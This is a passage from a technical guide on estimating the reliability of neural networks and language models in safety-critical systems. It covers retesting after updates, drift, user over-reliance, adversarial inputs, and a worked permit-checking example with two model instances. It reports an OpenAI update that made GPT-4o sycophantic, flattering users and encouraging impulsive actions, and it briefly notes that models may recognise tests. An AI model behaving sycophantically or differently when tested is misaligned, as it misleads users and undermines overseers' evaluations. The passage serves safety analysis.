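Adelard warns that a test result applies only to the version tested. When developers change an ordinary program, they retest only the parts the change could affect. This doesn't work for a network, because retraining can alter its behaviour in places that seem unrelated to the change. Adelard therefore expects developers to repeat the whole validation after almost any change, and thinks this may be practical only for systems that need few updates.

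The average failure probability can stay the same while the errors move to different demands, as it did for networks trained from different seeds. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 1% of demands but share only half of those failures. On one demand in 200, the new version then fails where the old one succeeded. If the operator assigned someone to check the conditions in which the old version failed, that person will miss most of the new errors.

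For example, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing the changes separately missed their combined effect, as in BMW's example.

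The update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update four days after the release started, and the withdrawal took about a day. A version that fails ten times as often raises the yearly average failure rate by about 10% if it is withdrawn after four days, and by about 74% if it stays in use for a month.

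OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. A team that wanted 30,000 judged demands for each version would have to judge about 400 a day, and would finish just as the next version arrived.

### Same weights, different behaviour

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarises the company's technical account, attributes this to a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second bug was a wrong setting on one type of server, which corrupted some output from three models.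 The third was in a compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Each bug produced different symptoms on different chips, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. The average failure rate would not have helped much either. Suppose a model normally fails on 1% of requests, but on 5% of those affected by a bug. The overall rate rises to only 1.04% if the bug affects 1% of requests, and to 1.64% if it affects 16%.

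These bugs belong in the basic event for the ordinary code around the network. Repairing that code doesn't change the weights, so the old test results become valid again. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, the routine checks that developers write for individual pieces of code.

A second set of problems, in spring 2026, came from the product built around the models. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces complaints about its programming agent to three changes:

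- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent went on working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
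- On 16 April it told the agent to keep its text short, for instance to 25 words between uses of a tool. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The same models were unaffected when customers used them through Anthropic's API, so an assessor who tested them there would have found nothing wrong. An idle hour triggered the deletion bug, and tests made up of fresh sessions would never include one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

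The loss of the agent's reasoning resembles forgetting in a person, although it happened suddenly and a software patch fixed it. After such incidents, it is safer to assign the failure probability to a whole configuration (the weights, standing instructions, reasoning setting, tools and serving software) and to retest when any of them changes.

An agent that saves notes between sessions changes without anybody editing it. Copies that start out identical diverge as their notes accumulate, so a test of an agent with an empty memory is weak evidence of how one that has worked for a year will behave. OpenAI saw cases in which stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. Testers can check for such effects by copying the memories of a few deployed agents and rerunning the original tests with them.

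### When the demands change

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs a component receives. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install in one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. Training tends to improve accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase if the rare cases become common. Adelard adds that drift can come from changes in how a plant operates or from sensors that slowly degrade. When a sensor degrades, physical wear raises the network's failure probability, and the remedy is to replace the sensor.

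Users can also change the demands. OpenAI found that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A sycophantic answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font.

If only the shares of each kind of input change, the analyst can reweight the old test results. But the National Academies point out that many systems will meet things that did not exist during training or were missing from the training data, such as a new kind of vehicle. A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps, but it can miss some of them because networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A network trained without examples of pedestrians lying down may have no feature for posture, and could treat a person on the ground as an ordinary part of the road.

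### Users who come to rely on it

Supervisors tend to intervene less as they grow used to a system, so the failure probability of a safeguard can change even when the network and its inputs do not. Adelard adds that users who have seen a system handle easy cases may trust it on hard ones, and may keep trusting it after drift has made it worse.

Suppose a network gives wrong advice on 1% of demands and its user at first catches 90% of the errors, so one demand in 1,000 ends in an uncaught error. If a year of good advice reduces the share caught to 50%, the rate rises to five in 1,000, even though the network hasn't changed. If a new version gives wrong advice on only 0.1% of demands but the user stops checking, the rate is one in 1,000 again, no better than at the start.

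Trust can also fall too low, as when people start to ignore an alarm after too many false ones. Either way, the analyst should measure the user's error-catching rate again after months of use, by inserting known errors where it is safe.

### Opponents who search for weak inputs

A failure probability averaged over ordinary demands is the wrong measure when an opponent chooses the inputs, as attackers do when they use certain phrases against agents. The National Academies report that stickers and other small alterations have fooled vision systems in the real world. On a well-established benchmark of images altered to cause mistakes, even the best networks still got nearly 30% of the images wrong.

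A network can have a very low average failure probability and still be easy to attack. If it fails on one input in 10,000, an attacker trying random inputs has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 30,000. A tester needs the same 30,000 demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000. Attackers can automate their attempts and have much better methods than random search.

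For this branch of the event tree, the analyst needs the frequency of attempted attacks and the probability that a determined attack succeeds. The best evidence for that probability is a trial in which skilled people try to break the system. The results go out of date quickly because attackers invent new methods. Fixing one input that breaks the system also helps less than fixing a fault in a program, because the attacker will look for another such input.

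### What evidence survives a change

Under IEC 61508, a record of past use counts only if the system and the conditions of use are both identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. They write that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

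*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using an old system's probability distribution as the prior for its replacement is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. Suppose the old system might have been either excellent or poor. Failure-free tests of the new system quickly rule out a poor one, so the assessor concludes that it is probably excellent. But the replacement for a poor system may be only somewhat better, and could pass the tests and still fail later. The old distribution gives that possibility too little weight.

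They use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case that fits both the assessor's knowledge of the old system and c, the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one. In one example, the old system's failure probability averages about one in 1,000. (It follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000.) The new system's average failure probability is then:

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Old distribution as the prior | Worst case, c = 99% | Worst case, c = 90% |
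|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 25,500 | 1 in 7,400 |

With c at 90%, no number of tests can bring the worst case below about one in 9,500, because the 10% of doubt may apply to exactly the cases where the old system was most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a conservative value for an ordinary bug fix, which raises the limit to about one in 1,400.

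Partial confidence in an improvement may therefore be worse than none. In a similar example with c at 90%, 100,000 failure-free tests support a failure probability of about one in 8,800. A conventional calculation that ignores the old system needs only about 40,000 tests to support that figure with 99% confidence. When c is 100%, the old record reduces the tests needed for a stricter target from 175,000 to 100,000. The comparison is rough because one method gives an average and the other an upper bound. A c near 100% is hard to justify for a retrained network because its developers cannot predict what else has changed. For example, OpenAI believed that its update was an improvement, but the update made the model sycophantic.

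Some changes are much easier to defend, such as adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, a case Salako and colleagues consider. The enlarged system should fail only on demands that the old one also failed on, so its failure probability cannot be higher unless the addition has a design mistake. An operator can thus keep most of the old evidence by leaving the weights alone and adding a program to block dangerous outputs, but not by retraining the network to avoid those outputs.

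The same reasoning applies to a move into easier conditions. A record from a foggy region supports use in a clear one, provided that, in any given weather, the network fails equally often in both places. Littlewood and colleagues mention a case in which that kind of belief was wrong. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, whose flight turned out to be more demanding for the unit, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

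Retesting takes less labelling if the old version can run on the same inputs as the new one. Wherever both give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so people need to judge only the disagreements. Suppose two pedestrian detectors disagree on 90 of 30,000 images, and the new one is wrong on 30 of those and the old one on 60. The new version's failure probability is lower by 30 in 30,000, or one in 1,000. This measures only the difference, so the analyst still needs the old version's failure probability in the same conditions. The method is also little use for free text, where two answers almost always differ in wording.

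### How many demands reveal a change

An operator can watch the failure count after a release, which also avoids the problem of models that recognise tests. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, the number of demands is approximately:

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a doubling of a small probability, the formula reduces to about 8/p₀. Failures come in whole numbers, so an exact calculation adds about 15% to this. For a tenfold rise, the exact calculation is simple because the operator can raise the alarm at the second failure.

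| Old failure probability | Demands to detect a doubling | Demands to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 3,000 |

The fleet of 1,000 cars that meets three million pedestrians a year would collect 80,000 encounters in about ten days, whereas one car would need 27 years. By then the fleet would have missed about 16 pedestrians instead of the usual eight. The method works only if somebody notices every miss. If the failure probability doubles only in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog, the fleet would need nearly three years to collect 80,000 encounters in fog.

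Small declines are hard to detect even when failures are common. Detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, for example, takes about 1,100 runs. An operator who runs a weekly check at the 5% level will also get two or three false alarms a year.

Monitoring the causes of failure is often quicker. Foggy images, unfamiliar objects and times when a person overruled the network are far more frequent than failures, and counting them doesn't require knowing the right answer for each demand. These counts will not reveal a bug in the serving software, though, because such a bug leaves the inputs unchanged.

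### Freezing the network or letting it adapt

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. Adelard draws a similar distinction between pre-trained and continuously learning systems. Developers of a learning system would have to show that every change it could undergo is safe. Adelard considers that infeasible in most cases and would allow such systems only where the plant can tolerate anything they might do.

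The argument for adapting a network is that the world around it changes. The National Academies concluded that systems in open surroundings need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new phenomena, collect data on them and retrain. Retraining conflicts with freezing the network less than it seems to, because it can happen away from the vehicle or plant. Each release is then a learned system that engineers can test before anyone depends on it.

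The remaining decision is how often to release. Suppose drift steadily doubles a frozen network's failure probability over a year, from one to two in 1,000, and retraining restores it. The average failure probability is then 1.5 in 1,000 with yearly retraining, about 1.13 with quarterly retraining and about 1.04 with monthly retraining. If each release needs 30,000 judged demands at a minute each, judging takes 500 hours a year for yearly releases, 2,000 for quarterly ones and 6,000 for monthly ones. Quarterly releases bring most of the benefit of monthly ones for a third of the judging time. Faster drift or faster judging would favour more frequent releases.

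It makes sense to let a component learn in service when the risk model assumes no risk reduction from it. For example, a boiler controller could reasonably keep learning if the relief valve and the cut-off switch can handle its worst possible choices.

Operators who update a network should keep the previous version ready to run. Its test record is still valid as long as the conditions of use have not changed, so it is the only replacement that needs no new testing.

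## Choosing and combining the paradigms in a worked example

An analyst with up-to-date test results still has to choose how to model a network in a fault tree. The same measured miss rate can lead to estimates a hundred times apart, depending on whether the analyst treats the network as hardware, software or a person.

The case and numbers in this example are invented. A chemical plant requires a written permit before anybody opens a pipe or repairs a machine. The permit lists the valves to close and the power supplies to switch off, and a permit that omits any of these is unsafe. Two instances of one language model, A and B, read every permit, and either can block it. About 100 unsafe permits arrive each year. In tests, each instance missed 1% of unsafe permits on average. The analyst wants to know how many unsafe permits a year both instances will miss.

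### One miss rate, five answers

The yearly number of double misses is:

100 × P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has)

The first two factors multiply to 1, because either instance alone misses one unsafe permit a year. The answer therefore equals the last factor, on which the paradigms differ.

| Assumption | Chance that B misses, given that A has | Double misses a year | Or about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
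| Independent hardware | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Hardware with a 10% beta factor | (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009²) / 0.01 = 0.108 | 0.11 | 9 years |
| Two people with moderate dependence | (1 + 6 × 0.01) / 7 = 0.151 | 0.15 | 7 years |
| One triggering condition | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Software that fails identically on the same input | 1 | 1.0 | 1 year |

For the triggering condition, suppose that 4% of unsafe permits cover two jobs at once. Each instance misses a quarter of these and none of the others, which gives the measured average miss rate of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. Whenever A misses a permit, the permit covers two jobs, so B misses it a quarter of the time. If contractors start combining jobs and the share rises to 12%, the number of permits that both instances miss rises to 100 × 0.12 × 0.25² = 0.75 a year. An analyst using any of the other assumptions would keep the old estimate until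 somebody measured the miss rate again.

The formula for moderate dependence comes from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the method in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five of the handbook's levels of dependence as one equation:

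P(B fails, given that A has) = d + (1 − d)k

Here k is the probability that B would fail if the two were independent, and d is the degree of dependence. THERP sets d to 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, one seventh for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. In the permit case, low dependence gives 0.06 double misses a year and high dependence gives 0.51. From zero to complete dependence, the human paradigm alone covers the entire hundredfold range. The rows of the table also correspond to d values of 0, 10%, 14%, 24% and 100%.

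The handbook set these values without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate d from student operators running a simplified reactor simulator. Their eight example pairs of actions gave values from about 20% to 100%. Each value rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Because every pair failed together at least once, the examples could not have shown weak dependence.

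For two instances of a model, A and B, the analyst can measure d by running B on permits that A missed. Out of 40 such permits, B should miss fewer than one if the instances are independent, about 4 with the beta factor, 6 with moderate dependence, 10 with the triggering condition and all 40 if they fail identically. Forty permits are too few to distinguish 4 from 6 but enough to rule out the extremes. At a miss rate of 1%, collecting 40 misses takes about 4,000 unsafe permits, or 40 years of this plant's supply, so testers would have to write most of them or borrow them from other plants.

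Guidance for human reviewers would probably mislead the analyst here. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to assume dependence between two human actions only if there is a psychological reason for it, usually a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists through both. That is sensible for two people, who may understand the situation differently, but two instances with the same weights and the same text start from the same understanding. Whaley and colleagues add that new information can break the dependence, which suggests giving B a source that A lacks, such as the plant's own register of valves.

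It also matters whether B can see A's verdict. In the NRC's newer dependency method, IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst represents dependence as a change in the context of the later action. If B reads "approved by A" at the top of the permit, its context has changed and it may become more lenient. If the instances work separately, A's miss doesn't affect B, though the analyst can infer from it that the permit is probably difficult.

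### What the spread means for a decision

Suppose the plant's limit is one unsafe job every five years, or 0.2 a year, and there is no check after the two instances. The estimates that assume independence, the beta factor or moderate dependence meet this limit, while those that assume the triggering condition or identical failure exceed it. An analyst who wanted approval could therefore get it by choosing one of the first three assumptions.

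The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in risk models, NUREG-1855, calls this model uncertainty, meaning that there are several ways to model something and none is clearly more correct. The analyst may ignore the alternatives only if there is a consensus model, one with a published basis, peer review and wide use. If there are two consensus models, they should give similar results, but these five assumptions give very different ones.

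The analyst could give each assumption a weight and average the results. Equal weights would give 0.30 double misses a year, but two thirds of that comes from the assumption of identical failure, so the average would depend mostly on the weight given to that assumption. According to the NRC's guidance, weighting is not typical, and the analyst should check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. Bands a factor of ten wide, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, would not help either, because 0.15 and 0.25 would fall in the same band even though the limit lies between them.

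A later safeguard can make the spread unimportant. If the crew compares the permit with the actual equipment before starting and catches nine out of ten unsafe permits, the rate of unsafe jobs lies between once in 1,000 years and once in ten years, and every row meets the limit. Porthin and colleagues found the same effect in their benchmark of reactor models. Assuming fully independent subsystems greatly increased the estimated reliability of the shutdown signal but reduced the estimated frequency of core damage by only 19% to 35%, because most of the risk came from other equipment.

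The crew's figure of nine in ten has to be estimated from permits that both instances missed, because a permit that covers two jobs may confuse people too, and a crew that sees two approvals may look less carefully.

### Building the combined entry

The analyst can use different paradigms for different parts of the checker. Its servers are hardware, the code that passes permits to it is ordinary software, and its misses depend on the permit. An analyst who puts all of these failures into one basic event has to treat them as equally likely to affect both instances. GRS, one of the teams in Porthin and colleagues' benchmark, grouped hardware and software failures this way and had to apply the same common-cause model to both, which is why software contributed so little to its result.

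Suppose testers run 3,000 archived unsafe permits through the model ten times each, on healthy servers. Most misses involve two kinds of permit. The model also misses three permits on every run, for no reason that anyone can see. The analyst then builds this entry:

| Event | Working, per unsafe permit | Double misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| One server is down and the other instance misses | 2 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.01 |
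| The serving software cuts off the end of the permit for both instances | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| The permit covers two jobs (2% of unsafe permits, and each instance misses a fifth) | 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| The permit cites an outdated drawing (1%, and each instance misses half) | 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| The model misses the permit on every run (0.1%) | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| The permit is of a kind nobody has listed | 1/3,002 = 0.0003 | 0.03 |
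| Total | 0.0052 | 0.52 |

The server event can occur only because the plant lets a permit go ahead on one check when the other server is down. When both servers are down, the permit waits. The fault in the serving software is present 1% of the time and hides the danger in 5% of unsafe permits.

The permits that the model misses on every run need a single event shared by A and B, which no AND gate reduces.

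To estimate how often a permit is of an unlisted kind, the analyst can count safe permits as well as unsafe ones, since both show what kinds exist. The plant's latest 3,000 permits all fit a kind in the archive, which gives an average estimate of 1 in 3,002 and an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. The analyst assumes that both instances miss every permit of an unlisted kind. The estimate could still be too low if unsafe permits are more likely than safe ones to be of an unlisted kind.

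The model's own misses still total 1% for each instance (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001). But because they fall on fewer permits, they now produce 0.43 double misses a year, compared with 0.25 when the analyst assumed a single difficult kind. Dividing a kind of permit into subkinds can raise the estimate of double misses but cannot lower it. An analyst with coarse categories should therefore expect the true figure to be higher than the estimate.

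With only one instance, the plant would miss about 1.08 unsafe permits a year. The second instance therefore prevents about half of the misses, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would have expected 99%. A short conventional program that compares drawing numbers with the current register would remove the largest event and reduce the total to 0.27.

*Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* is a precedent for such a compact entry. It models the follow-up to Porthin and colleagues' benchmark with only common cause failures and high-level failure events, and does the complicated calculations in the background.

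These numbers all apply to one version of the model. Suppose earlier versions had miss rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the next version is equally likely to resemble any of them. If the miss rate changes by the same factor for each kind of permit, the totals are 0.22, 0.52 and 1.62 double misses a year, which average 0.79. The total roughly triples when the miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

The analyst has to use the same draw for both instances. The NRC's guidance calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. If two basic events take their probabilities from the same data, their uncertainties must vary together. Drawing separate miss rates for A and B would give 0.66 instead of 0.79, because the simulation would include cases in which A is the good version and B the bad one.

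At 0.79 double misses a year, the crew has to notice at least three out of four to meet the limit of 0.2. For the version with a 2% miss rate, the crew has to notice about seven out of eight. A plant manager can check whether the crew meets this requirement by planting unsafe permits in a drill.

### From observations to a treatment

An analyst can choose how to treat each part of the entry by checking facts, without deciding whether a neural network is more like a machine, a program or a person.

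| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does rerunning the same input change the answer? | Credit a second instance with the measured share of misses that it catches | Use one event for all instances and give no credit for the second |
| Do failures cluster on certain inputs? | Give each kind of input its own event and frequency | Use one average per demand, if there were enough failures to reveal a cluster |
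| Are the copies identical in weights, instructions and input? | Use shared events for misses and serving faults | Run the backup on the main component's failures and use the result |
| Does one copy see the other's verdict? | Test the pair in that order as one component | Treat a miss by one only as evidence that the input is hard |
| Does a fault stop the answer instead of altering it? | Use a hardware failure rate, and model what the plant does without an answer | Count it as a wrong output |
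| Will somebody update the model? | Use a range across versions, and retest each new one | Use one probability until the inputs or the surrounding software change |

The answers can differ between parts of one system. In the permit case, rerunning the model often changes its output for a two-job permit but never for the three permits it always misses, so the analysis credits the second instance only for the first kind.

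None of these answers leads to a fixed level such as THERP's "moderate". The formula is still a convenient way to record a measurement, since d summarises in one number how much a backup helps. If B repeats 10 of A's 40 misses, d is about 24%.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can find most mistakes in such an entry without knowing much about neural networks:

- The entry gives a miss rate without saying what counts as a miss, or which version produced it.
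- The units are wrong. When the teams in Porthin and colleagues' benchmark compared their models, they found failure data that somebody had read as per hour instead of per demand. The comparison exposed the mistake, which is a good reason to have a second analyst build a small model separately.
- An AND gate joins two copies, or two models from different vendors, with no test of the backup on the main component's failures.
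- A number comes from another kind of component, such as a beta factor for valves or an error rate for control-room crews.
- One cause appears twice, for instance because the 3,000 test permits had already passed through the faulty serving software.
- An average estimate and an upper bound appear in the same sum. For unlisted permits, the two differ by a factor of three.
- The frequencies of the triggering conditions come from the archive, and nobody has compared them with this year's permits.
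- The software has discarded a combination of failures before anybody saw it. Risk models drop combinations below a cutoff, so a wrongly assumed independence can hide the most important one. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, recommend solving the model once with every human error probability set to a high value, such as 1, to find all the combinations. The same trick works for network errors.

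### When to leave the number out

Human reliability analysts sometimes replace a very small calculated probability with a minimum value, because below a certain level, other unlikely events matter as much as the error they are modelling. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for a single human error. Their example of an unlikely event is a heart attack, which kills men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour.

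Some analysts apply a similar minimum to combinations of errors. Presley and colleagues see reasons for this, since methods vary in quality and leave out causes such as illness and a poor safety culture. But a minimum can make the model count one cause several times. Suppose two accident sequences involve different combinations of errors, and the analyst raises the probability of each combination to 1 in 100,000. If that minimum represents the chance of a single heart attack that would cause both combinations, the total should be 1 in 100,000, but the model adds the two and gets 2 in 100,000.

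A minimum failure probability designed for people is much too low for copies of a network. If the plant ran three copies and the analyst assumed independence, the calculated probability of all three missing an unsafe permit would be 1 in a million. Raising it to the minimum of 1 in 100,000 gives 0.001 misses a year, about 1/500 of the combined entry for two copies. For an identical copy, the natural conservative value is d = 100%, which gives no credit for the extra instance.

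Presley and colleagues recommend using the minimum as a sensitivity test. The analyst makes a best estimate, then repeats the calculation with the conservative minimum. If the result still meets the limit, the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst identifies the accident scenarios responsible for the increase, describes how the plant would cope with them, and proposes a further measure if the description is unconvincing.

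For the permits, the best estimate with the crew's check is 0.079 unsafe jobs a year. With no credit for the second instance, the estimate is about 0.125, still below the limit of 0.2. Only the version with a 2% miss rate exceeds the limit, at about 0.21. A manager who trusted the crew's check and could rule out that version would not need the combined entry to make this decision, though the entry would still help find the problem with outdated drawings.

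Conservative values and bounds work only for gaps the analyst knows about. The NRC's guidance states that no analysis can address failure modes nobody has recognised, and leaves them to defence in depth (several layers of protection), safety margins and monitoring. Monitoring is weak in this case because, as Bye points out, maintenance can introduce latent failures, which have no effect at the time. If a missed permit leaves a standby pump's valve shut, the plant may not discover it until an emergency, so a year without accidents is poor evidence that the checker works.

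The analyst should decline to give a failure probability when an attacker can choose the inputs, when nobody can describe the range of demands, or when new versions arrive faster than testers can judge them. The analyst can instead assume that the checker always fails and ask whether the rest of the plant meets the limit. In this example, 100 unsafe permits a year would reach the crew, which would have to notice 99.8% of them to meet the limit, and no plant should count on that.

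The plant then needs an independent safeguard. Bye suggests letting the safety claim depend on traditional systems instead of the AI, and notes that people have more time to check off-line work such as maintenance than to check actions in a control room. Suppose the plant adds an interlock that prevents a job from starting until sensors show that the right valves are closed, and that the interlock fails once in every 100 uses. With the crew's check, 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 unsafe jobs go ahead each year, which meets the limit with no credit for the language model. But the interlock has to take its list of valves from the plant's drawings, because a list taken from the permit would omit the same valve that the permit left out.
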